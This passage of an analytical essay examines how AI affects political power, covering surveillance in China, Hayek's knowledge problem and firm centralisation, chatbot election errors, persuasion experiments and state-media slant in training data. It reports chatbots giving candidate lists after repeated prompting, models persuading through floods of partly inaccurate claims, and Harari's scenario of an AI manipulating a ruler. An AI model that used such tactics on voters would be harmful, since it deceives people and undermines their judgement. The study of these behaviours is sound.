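Surveillance technology already seems to help the Chinese government limit unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China with nearly three million government contracts. In the quarter after an episode, local police agencies bought more facial-recognition software and more high-resolution cameras. Because police buy the software where they expect trouble, comparing places with and without it would not show whether it works. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that makes protests more likely, and found that it had a smaller effect on unrest where the police had already built up more of this technology. AI bought by other parts of the government made no such difference, which suggests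 that the policing software was responsible, rather than wealth or modernity in general. Agencies that bought more of the software also hired fewer police afterwards.

The sales also helped the industry. Within two years of a first politically motivated contract, firms produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary customers. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other, but they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their count of unrest comes from a database built on news reports, so if the same police agencies also became better at keeping protests out of the news, the drop in unrest would look larger than it was.

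Facial recognition identifies people who have already come out to protest. This makes protest more dangerous, which gives everyone else another reason to hide what they think. In Kuran's terms, it raises the number of other protesters each person waits for before joining, but it doesn't reveal that number to the police.

Software that reads messages could come closer to private opinion, but fear distorts its data as well. Suppose that 30% of citizens oppose the government and only a third of them ever reveal this in writing. Analyzing the messages of 1,000 people would put opposition at 10%, give or take two percentage points. Analyzing those of ten million would shrink the margin of error to 0.02 points, but the estimate would still be 10%. The central objection to digital dictatorship in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, is that a system trained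 on a frightened public learns from evasive and censored signals.

The objection is good but easy to overstate. People are more careful about what they post than about what they search for, whom they phone or whether they use software to get around censorship, and an AI system could combine data on all of these. It would be least reliable at identifying people who conceal their views well. Police learn who the dissidents are mainly by catching them, so a system trained on police records would learn to recognise the careless ones. That may be enough to break up an organised opposition, because organisers have to communicate with many people. It is much less useful for predicting sudden mass protests like those of 1989, in which most marchers had never organised anything.

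Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, goes further than Harari. Two decades ago he drew a "J-curve" relating a country's openness to its stability. Very closed countries are fairly stable, very open ones are even more stable, and those in between are the most likely to break down. In the Nepali Times, Bremmer predicts that AI will at first make both the most closed and the most open countries more fragile. Later, as a few states and companies gain control of the best models, it could make closed systems more stable than open ones. He thinks widely available open-source models could prevent this.

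Bremmer makes a forecast but doesn't test it, and his evidence about the last twenty years includes Hungary, where voters have since removed the government he mentions. The forecast is still plausible for surveillance states, given what Beraja and colleagues found. But it is about stability, and a government can become harder to overthrow without getting better at noticing problems such as failing hospitals.

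### Finding failed policies

In *Spirals of Delusion*, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace (2022) say they think AI could make that second problem worse. Farrell (2023) recalls in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that he co-wrote the essay out of irritation with Harari's. The three accept that algorithms are biased everywhere. In a democracy, people harmed by a biased hiring algorithm can protest, sue or go to a newspaper, with some chance of success. In an autocracy, leaders are likely to miss the same bias. If officials then act on the algorithm's output and feed the results back into it, the system will confirm the government's beliefs instead of testing them.

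The political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts found that censorship can affect language models through their training text. They compared models trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, with models trained on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which the Chinese government blocks. The models trained on Baidu Baike associated words such as "democracy" with more negative terms. If a ruler used such a model to sort public comments, it might misclassify the complaints the ruler most needed to understand. However, these models were much simpler than today's, and a government can let its engineers train on foreign text that its citizens may not read. Censorship has not stopped Chinese companies from building strong general models such as DeepSeek. Any damage is more likely to appear on political questions than in coding or mathematics.

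The distorted-data objection is weakest where a failure leaves physical traces. Martinez's satellite data did not depend on honest officials. A government with good satellite images and crop models could have estimated China's 1959 harvest within weeks, without asking anyone in the villages. Automatic air-quality monitors have already reduced this kind of distortion in China. Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that reported pollution rose sharply as soon as the monitors replaced equipment that local officials could manipulate, which suggests that officials had been hiding pollution. Officials do adapt. In Xi'an, some stuffed cotton yarn into the monitors, but they had to break into a monitoring station to do it, and they went to prison.

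A language model that reads complaints could bypass officials in the same way. The province in Pan and Chen's study could have a model collect every public post about the prefecture and list the accusations by office. The list would have included the 61 complaints the prefecture left out in 2014. This improvement is the strongest reason to think Farrell and colleagues are too pessimistic about what rulers will know. The improvement would last only as long as people kept posting. Once the prefecture's leaders knew the province was reading the posts, they would have more reason to find and frighten the people who wrote them, or to get the websites to remove them.

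Other failures leave few traces outside people's heads. An army's officers know whether their soldiers would fight, and teachers know whether their pupils have learned anything or just passed a test. Sensors can't replace what these people would say if it were safe to speak.

### Why a better-informed ruler might still do nothing

The Stasi also reported on failures. In the summer of 1989 it told East Germany's leaders of anger over shortages and travel restrictions, even among members of the ruling party. The leaders changed little until crowds had filled the streets. Similarly, China's government kept its strict Covid controls in 2022 until protests broke out in several cities in November. On 7 December it announced the largest easing since the pandemic began. Police detained or put pressure on some of the protesters. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* treats the sudden reversal as a sign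 that surveillance had left the leaders uncertain. But they almost certainly knew that lockdowns were costly and disliked. It's at least as likely that they kept the controls because they had not yet decided that continuing was worse than the embarrassment of stopping.

The earlier inequality for when a self-interested ruler changes course can include this difference. Let *m* be the share of a policy's harm, *H*, that the ruler knows about. As before, *s* is the share that comes back to the ruler and *k* is the cost of changing course. The ruler expects to suffer only from the harm that is visible, and so acts when

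*smH* > *k*, or equivalently *H* > *k*/(*sm*)

Suppose that *k* is 10, the share of the harm that comes back to the ruler, *s*, is a fifth, and the ruler sees half of it. Correction begins when the harm passes 100. If AI reveals all of it, correction begins at 50, and the country is better off. But if the same technology also helps the police prevent protests, *s* falls. If it falls to a twentieth, correction begins only at 200, so the ruler tolerates twice as much harm as before AI, despite seeing all of it.

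Some evidence suggests that officials in an autocracy respond to this sort of pressure. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) sent online requests for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments, and about a third answered. Counties answered considerably more often when the writer threatened to organise a protest or complain to higher authorities, but a writer's claim to be a loyal party member made no difference. AI surveillance would weaken the threat of protest by making protests less likely. A model that carries complaints past local officials to their superiors would strengthen the threat of complaint and could well make counties and prefectures behave better, though it can't put the same pressure on the ruler, who has no superior.

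AI could also remove a dictator's reason for tolerating journalists. In the numerical example above, a free press was worth 8 to the dictator and carried an expected danger of 5. Suppose AI can supply 6 of the 8 by watching officials directly. The press then adds only 2, which is less than the danger, so the dictator closes it. The dictator is now safer but less informed, because AI supplies 6 where the press supplied 8. Citizens lose more, because they never see what the AI reports. This is a deduction from a simple model, and no one has yet observed it, but it implies that AI could end a ruler's tolerance of journalists even if it is worse than they are at finding failures.

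### An adviser nobody can check

Fear of their subordinates also leads rulers to choose less competent ones. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a working paper published by the Becker Friedman Institute, models how this happens. Repression makes a dictator safer for now, but it also gives the dictator more to lose, because a ruler who has jailed and killed opponents can expect worse treatment after losing power. The dictator therefore prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones, which makes disastrous decisions more likely. Even a calculating ruler can end up in what the paper calls an "informational bubble".

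An AI adviser could be highly competent without having a career to protect or a faction behind it. The model's trade-off between loyalty and competence would then disappear, but only if the ruler could be sure the AI was loyal. This may be the best argument that AI would repair the dictator's handicap.

Harari doubts that AI could restore the information a ruler loses by silencing critics. In *Nexus* he imagines a dictator whose AI warns that the defence minister is planning a coup. If the dictator believes the warning and has the minister killed, the AI has in effect decided who runs the army. If the dictator ignores it, the coup may happen. Harari compares this with the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and for years learned about Rome largely through Sejanus, the commander of his guard. An AI might gain power in a dictatorship by manipulating only one suspicious person, whereas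 in a democracy it would have to get past courts, a legislature and a press.

In *The Nerve*'s *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), Harari says that no less intelligent entity has ever controlled a more intelligent one. That is too strong, because people control experts who know far more than they do. Patients get second opinions, and ministers who know nothing about bridges employ engineers to inspect other engineers' work. But these methods work because the second expert is independent of the first and can disagree without being punished.

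A dictator could ask several AI systems the same question and compare their answers. If they had all learned from the same censored data, or if one company had built them all, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement would be as weak a sign of accuracy as agreement among 101 voters who had read the same newspaper. A useful second opinion would have to come from a system with different data and different builders. The dictator would also need people who were able to judge between the two systems and safe enough to report that the one the dictator preferred was wrong. Dictators get rid of such people because they could also tell others that the dictator was wrong.

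## Whether AI moves economic decisions to the centre

Even without fear, much useful economic knowledge never reaches a ministry or a head office, because the people who have it can't easily write it down or because it would be out of date by the time they did. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his best-known argument against central planning on this in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). The people who have this knowledge also keep some control as long as owners and officials depend on it, and AI could reduce that dependence.

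### Hayek's argument

Hayek was answering economists such as Oskar Lange, who believed that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek granted that a board of experts might master scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules. But production also depends on *local knowledge*, which people have about their own circumstances and find hard to write down or pass on. For example, someone may know that a machine is standing idle or that a ship is about to sail half empty. The board can't get this knowledge from statistics, because compiling them means adding together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may matter to the decision. The board will therefore have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

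That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices conveyed enough of that information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them have heard of the mine.

According to Hayek, others can use someone's local knowledge only if they leave the decision to that person or get his "active coöperation". Hayek was writing about efficiency, but needing someone's cooperation also gives that person a kind of power. In a work-to-rule protest, employees do exactly what the manual requires, and output usually falls because the manual leaves out much of what they know. An employer who wants them to use that knowledge has to offer something in return, such as better pay or a say in how the work is done.

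### A model of who should own what

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens to this argument if AI can record local knowledge and process all of it in one place. In slides for a workshop, they give their starting principle as "Co-locate knowledge and decision-making." Under this principle, decisions have to be made where the knowledge is, but an organisation can choose the place if the knowledge can be moved.

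Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the managers of two of its cafés. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, and headquarters can put effort into improving the chain. No contract can describe this effort fully, so each party tries harder the more of the resulting value it expects to keep. That share depends on what each could do if they stopped working together, which depends on who owns the cafés.

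Headquarters and the two managers divide the value by a rule called the Shapley value. Each party gets the average of what it would add to the business if the three joined one at a time, taken over every possible order. Because the managers can't do business together without headquarters, a manager who joins before headquarters adds only what she could achieve alone. This happens in half of the orders, so that amount has a weight of ½ in her share. In one order out of six she joins second, after headquarters, and in the remaining third she joins last.

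Three quantities matter:

- the *coordination gain*, λ: how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs several cafés together (1 means no gain);
- *local autonomy*, α: what that effort would achieve without headquarters, as a share of what it achieves with headquarters;
- *processing capacity*, *K*: the number of cafés whose information headquarters can handle in time.

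In the case Hayek described, the knowledge can't leave the manager's head. If headquarters owns both cafés and one manager walks out, it has a café that nobody knows how to run. Owning that café doesn't help headquarters do more with the manager who stayed, so headquarters has the same reason to invest whoever owns the buildings. But a manager who owns her café can carry on alone after a quarrel, so she keeps more of the value of what she learns, and she learns more. Control should therefore stay with her, because central ownership would weaken her incentive to learn without strengthening anyone else's incentives.

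Now let AI record what she knows, and let headquarters own the record. A café whose manager has left is still worth having, so central ownership brings the coordination gain. Let *v* be the value her extra effort adds when she works with headquarters and only her own café. The part of her incentive that depends on ownership is λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if the managers do. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

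λ > 1 + 3α

It also gives headquarters more reason to invest, so above this threshold the whole business produces more. λ has to exceed 1.6 if a manager could achieve a fifth as much alone, and 2.5 if she could achieve half as much.

With *N* managers and a headquarters that can coordinate only *K* cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to make effort about twelve times as valuable when headquarters can process ten cafés, but only 1.2 times as valuable when it can process all of them. Some of this steep fall comes from a strong assumption. When headquarters owns a café but can't process its information, the formula counts the manager's work with headquarters there as worth nothing. If the café kept its ordinary, uncoordinated value instead, the same reasoning would give λ > 1 + (*N*/*K*) × α(*N* + 1)/(*N* −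 1), and extra capacity would matter less:

| Cafés headquarters can process (*K*) | Threshold for λ in the model | Threshold if the other cafés keep their ordinary value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The model's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership can be more productive even below the threshold, for instance if headquarters' own investment is especially valuable. The condition also concerns only the surplus (the total value after costs), not who receives it or who can object to a decision.

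An invented example shows how much ownership can change the division. Two cafés and a headquarters produce 150 together. If the managers own the cafés, each could make 30 alone or 60 with headquarters, and the Shapley rule gives the two managers 110 between them. If headquarters owns the cafés, the managers could make nothing without it, while headquarters could make 40 alone or 90 with one manager. The managers then get 57 between them. Even if central ownership raised the total to 180, they would get only 77. In the model, the parties choose the owner jointly, so managers could demand compensation before giving up their cafés. An employee whose recorded calls have already trained the company's software has much less to bargain with.

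The formula also omits accountability. A hundred café managers who decide separately will make many different mistakes, and each can see what worked at nearby cafés. When headquarters makes a wrong decision, it affects all hundred cafés at once, and the people best placed to notice the mistake may no longer have the authority to act differently.

### Evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in retailing. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said its co-founder Debbi Fields. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite, and head-office managers chose what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of US retailing rose from under 15%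 in the 1970s to over 40%. The share of retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017.

Nearly all of this happened before modern AI. It is decent evidence that cheaper computing and communication helped large chains, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reason that AI would push further in the same direction. But market share is a poor guide to who makes decisions, since a huge franchise can leave many decisions to its franchisees. National figures can also mislead about competition. When a chain opens in a town that had two supermarkets, shoppers there have more choice, even though retailing nationally has become more concentrated.

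### Knowledge that flows outward

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to the model, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralise decisions but describes three forces that could decentralise them.

Much of the knowledge that is hard to record is already at headquarters. A café franchise has usually put its local routines in a manual, while the people skilled in marketing and managing suppliers work at headquarters. AI could give an independent café owner the demand forecasts and stock control of a large chain. In the model, this raises α. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.8 in the chain of 100 cafés, the lowest threshold in the table would rise from 1.2 to 1.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this possibility, but expect the benefits of coordination to outweigh it where the cafés depend heavily on one another.

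Goldfarb also expects individuals to gain abilities that only organisations used to have. In one experiment, people working alone with AI did as well in an innovation challenge as teams without it. Online platforms such as Shopify and Amazon's marketplace already give small sellers advanced tools for payments and logistics. But while sellers on Amazon decide what to sell, Amazon sets the fees and decides who may stay. A platform can therefore host millions of independent businesses, few of which are able to refuse its terms.

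The last force is the speed of adoption. By late 2024, about 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, which was faster early adoption than computers or the internet had. Goldfarb sees no specific reason in the model why powerful AI would stay at headquarters, and thinks that competition between AI models, including open ones, would limit what any developer could impose. The argument is persuasive about access to AI, but control over it is harder to spread, because a company that rents its AI depends on a supplier who can raise the price or change the terms. A company is in a much stronger position if it can switch suppliers easily or run an open model on its own machines.

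Both sides cite the prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI will make possible a billion-dollar company with one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat such a company as centralisation, while Goldfarb treats it as possible decentralisation. It could be both, because thousands of such companies would spread economic power among more owners, but each would make its decisions without the hundreds of employees who would once have shared in them.

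### Markets that create knowledge

Followers of Hayek have a different objection, that the model treats knowledge as something that already exists and only has to be transferred. In a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) described competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown. Holding a race would be absurd if everyone knew the winner in advance. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 although its surveys suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. People wanted one only after it existed, so no planner could have found the demand in the data.

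Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI may improve planning inside firms and governments, but argues that such planning works best within a competitive market. A computer can simulate prices, but real prices come from people who stand to profit or lose.

This argument is strong against replacing markets with a single planner but much weaker against large companies. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, insisted on the Walkman over objections from the rest of the company, so the discovery came from the top of a big corporation. Discovery seems to need several companies, each free to try things its rivals consider foolish. If ten firms each have an independent 10% chance of trying an idea that would succeed, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them tries it. If they merge into one firm with one view of the market, the chance may be only 10%. A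 large firm could use AI to run many more experiments, for example by testing a different menu in every café, but it would test only the menus that headquarters thought worth testing.

The Cosmos Institute also argues that AI can't acquire the judgement of, say, a bank manager who senses that a borrower is hiding something. This is less convincing. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that no theory could teach, and the Institute acknowledges that cars now drive themselves.

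The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate, agrees with Hayek that an economy has to create information as well as process it. But he points out that the leading AI companies are in the business of centralising information. A market economy may therefore not provide the decentralisation Hayek wanted, and Acemoglu thinks preserving that decentralisation may require regulation.

### What firms have done so far

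AI might make firms smaller before it makes them larger. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguish *competence*, which is skill at tasks such as coding, from *coordination*, which is the ability to work with others without losing information or pursuing separate goals. In their simplest example, the most productive size for a firm is

1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1

where *c* is the average coordination ability of its members. At 0.75 the best size is six workers, and at 0.9 it is between 16 and 17. From 1 upwards there is no limit, and a larger firm always produces more per worker. Competence doesn't appear in the formula at all. In the fuller model, more competent AI can shrink firms because one human manager gets more done with AI agents. Better coordination can then tip the market suddenly towards giant firms. Copies of the same AI model might get past the limit that holds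 people back, since they can hand each other complete records of their work and have no careers of their own to protect.

Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind present these as scenarios, not forecasts. They consider current AI much better at tasks than at coordination. They cite 2025 tests in which groups of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks. Those models are now old, but Imas and colleagues also report that researchers running thousands of agents on open mathematical problems still struggle to make them divide the work. So far they see leaner startups and flatter hierarchies, but no large effect on employment or market structure.

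Adoption figures suggest that large firms are more likely to use AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records to study ChatGPT Enterprise, a version that organisations buy and manage centrally. The amount of text it produced grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. The American public companies that had adopted it were larger, more valuable and spent more on research than those that hadn't. The gap may be partly because small firms can buy a simpler plan or use another company's AI.

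Inside the adopting firms, employees across ranks used AI, and early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. This fits both Goldfarb's view that AI gives individuals new abilities and the fear that employees are turning what they know into records their employer can keep. Chatterji and colleagues also cite Kim and Koning's finding that startups built around AI are smaller and flatter than comparable firms.

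*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports a similar pattern among America's largest listed companies. Outside the technology sector, firms with the deepest AI adoption had around 20% more employees than those with minimal adoption, although firms in between had slightly fewer. Its results also suggest that firms already valued highly are more likely to adopt AI, so size and success may be causes of adoption as much as effects. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) finds that the top firms' share of AI hiring is also rising.

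These studies measure size, use and hiring, not who makes decisions. A better test would follow chains that introduce AI in some branches before others, and record who sets prices, hires staff and chooses stock before and after the change. Until somebody does this, the claim that AI moves decisions to headquarters rests mainly on theory and on the history of earlier computers.

### From economic power to political power

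An economy can become more centralised without power becoming more concentrated. A company can run every shop from head office and still lose customers to a rival, or lose a case brought by a regulator. Goldfarb is wary of drawing large political conclusions from a model of the firm. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also think the political effects depend on how society holds economic power to account, but they describe several ways that power could spread into politics. Large firms can lobby, and some control what the public reads and hears. If AI lowers the rewards of education, people may also learn fewer of the skills that help them take part in politics, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this an open question.

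A large firm can lobby more easily than several smaller ones because it doesn't have to get others to share the cost. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to each of ten firms, and a campaign for it would cost 15. No firm would pay for the campaign alone, and each would like the others to pay. A single firm of the same total size would gain 100, so it would fund the campaign itself. Mergers can also remove opponents. Separate firms often want different laws and expose flaws in one another's proposals, which helps legislators who lack the time to find those flaws themselves.

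Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) as evidence that money already shapes policy. Gilens and Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 policy changes proposed in the United States between 1981 and 2002 with the views of people on middle incomes, the views of people at the 90th income percentile and the positions of organised interest groups. They found that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence on policy, while average citizens had almost none.

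Critics soon questioned this result. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed the same data in *When do the Rich Win?* to see how often each income group got its way. Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy* reports that majorities of the two groups wanted opposite things in only 185 cases, and that the rich won 53% of them. Tossing a fair coin 185 times would produce a split at least that uneven nearly half the time.

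Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, answered a related criticism by distinguishing between getting the policies you want and having influence over them. Ordinary citizens often get the policies they favour, but he argues this is largely because richer people favour them too.

The newest critique, Enns's *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), points out that the views of people at the middle and the 90th percentile of income have a correlation of 0.94, which makes it very hard to tell whose views politicians follow. Gilens's earlier work dealt with such overlap by keeping only policies on which two groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns applied that method to simulated data in which people at the 10th and 90th percentiles had exactly equal influence. The results showed no influence for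 the poorer group and three times the true influence for the richer one. The 2014 article used another method, but Enns finds that its results depend heavily on an estimate of survey error that nobody can verify.

Enns does not claim to have shown that the groups are equal, because the same overlap prevents that too. When he treated the public as a single group, policy followed public opinion and the wishes of business groups to a roughly similar degree. On his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion, since proposals still passed more often when the affluent liked them more than the poor did. Enns doubts that this pattern is an advantage for the affluent, because it also holds for proposals most of them opposed.

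This evidence doesn't support the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence on policy. The surveys also can't measure the influence of the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to that of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. Gelman and Enns agree that billionaires probably have far more influence than such a family.

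Gilens's distinction between having influence and agreeing with people who have it may matter more in future than in the period he studied. If ordinary citizens got their way mainly because better-off people agreed with them, they are protected only while that agreement lasts. Most families at the 50th and 90th income percentiles live on wages, so AI that replaced both kinds of work could give them a shared interest in taxing the profits it generates. A small number of owners would oppose them, and the surveys behind this debate did not measure those owners' views or influence.

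## What happens when people learn about politics through a few AI systems

The owners of AI companies could influence politics without lobbying anyone if many voters relied on their systems for information. Newspaper owners have long had some of this power, but a newspaper prints the same words for all its readers, so rivals, officials and the people it accuses can read them and object in public. A search engine gives each user a list of sources to open and compare. A chatbot selects the sources, condenses them into one answer and can argue with a user who disagrees. These conversations are private, so usually only the user sees a wrong answer.

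Millions of people who all rely on one model may still get the same wrong answer. As with the 101 voters who copied one newspaper, adding more people does little to cancel out the errors in their shared source. A voter who reads only the chatbot's answers has a single source, controlled by one company, even if the chatbot draws on fifty independent outlets.

So far, only a minority of voters use AI this way. A September poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre, found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide whom to vote for (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Estimates depend heavily on the question asked. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton University, cites surveys that put election-related use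 between 8% and 40% of American adults. It adds that 65% of Americans at least sometimes see AI summaries in search results, which they may not count as using AI. In Britain, nearly 5% of voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the local elections of May 2026, according to Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*.

### Wrong answers about how to vote

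Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products on 63 close races. The researchers copied their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions so that they resembled what voters type. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained a mistake that could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. The products refused or failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

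McQue (2026) reported these results for the national public broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared the developer and web versions and got similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

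NPR also ran its own small test, asking five chatbots for recommendations on behalf of three invented New York voters. All five declined at first. After two or three more prompts, some of which said the voter was in a hurry, four of them gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. OpenAI objected that the test "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and did not represent normal use. Anthropic said users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American Claude conversations during one week in September.

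The error rates are high for questions with definite answers, but they don't show whether chatbots left voters worse informed. That depends on what those voters would otherwise have read, if anything. The large differences between products are mildly reassuring, because they mean the products can't all be making the same mistakes. Suppose ChatGPT is wrong 10% of the time and Copilot 25%, and a voter checks ChatGPT's answers against Copilot's. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 2.5% of the time (0.1 × 0.25), so the comparison will expose three-quarters of ChatGPT's errors. But if Copilot repeats every one of ChatGPT's errors because both relied on the same websites, both will be wrong 10% of the time, and the comparison will expose none of them.

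Chatbots do share sources of this kind. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test of six chatbots on addresses in every American county. Many of the errors in more than 3,000 voter guides came from inaccurate websites that also appeared to have been made with AI. A mistake by one model can therefore reach the users of another through the web. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) warns that such loops between AI systems and people are already reducing the variety of information that both draw on.

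If a newspaper prints the wrong voter registration deadline, readers will often notice and complain. To find out how often chatbots were wrong, someone had to collect more than 150,000 of their answers. But once a company knows about a chatbot's error, it can correct the error for every user at once, which nobody can do with a false rumour.

### Persuading people with a flood of claims

A chatbot instructed to persuade voters could also change their opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. When the model's only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible, participants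 ended up 8.3 points closer to its position than a control group that had no such conversation. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect to 10.6 points. This worked much better than tailoring arguments to each person, which many people worry about but which added less than half a point. When told to focus on facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Few people would check 25 claims during a nine-minute conversation, so adding claims can increase a model's persuasiveness more than getting some of them wrong reduces it.

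Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Further training aimed at persuasion could matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Two versions of GPT-4o were 3.5 points apart, though they were probably the same size and differed in how OpenAI had trained them after their initial training. A company could make its chatbot considerably more persuasive in an ordinary update without its users noticing.

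*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that newer systems are more persuasive than a group of elite competitive debaters that included four world champions.

These experiments probably overstate how persuasive AI would be in an election campaign. The participants were paid to take part, while most voters can close the window as soon as a chatbot starts to lecture them. Opinions about single issues may also change more easily than votes, and the leaflets in the Metaketa field trials did not detectably change votes. Rival campaigns can use the same techniques, and if anyone can make a small open model highly persuasive, the largest companies will not be the only ones able to do so.

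Unlike a small campaign, those companies have an audience that already comes to them with questions. Suppose that 40% of voters consult the same chatbot before an election, and that it persuades 2% of them to switch from one candidate to the other. Then 0.8% of all voters switch, which changes the gap between the candidates by 1.6 percentage points, enough to decide some close races. If the same voters were spread evenly over ten chatbots, five favouring each candidate, the effects would cancel out.

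### Slant that nobody ordered

Governments that control the press at home may already be influencing chatbots built abroad through the text used to train them. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese authorities had scripted or distributed. They then looked for long passages from these articles in a public collection of web text of the kind developers use for training. They found such passages in 1.64% of the collection's Chinese documents, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was between 3% and 24% for documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of them.

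Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by training an open model, Llama 2, further on it. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy.

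Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Waight and colleagues also studied 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models were more likely to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

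No single result proves that state media caused the slant, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, and countries with a free press differ from others in many ways. The retraining experiment is the best evidence of causation, but it used a small model whose original training included little Chinese. Taken together, the studies are strong evidence that state media contributes to the slant, though not that it explains all of it. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, repeated the main comparisons on current systems and found the same patterns.

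This makes media capture useful to a government beyond its own borders. State outlets don't need to charge readers, so their articles stay free for anyone to copy, while many independent newspapers put theirs behind a paywall. The effect could be greatest in languages with little other text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, the language of a minority that China's government has subjected to mass detention.

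### Slant from the companies themselves

A developer can also change a chatbot's answers directly. According to Waight and colleagues, xAI has acknowledged that a software change steered its chatbot Grok towards a particular political topic.

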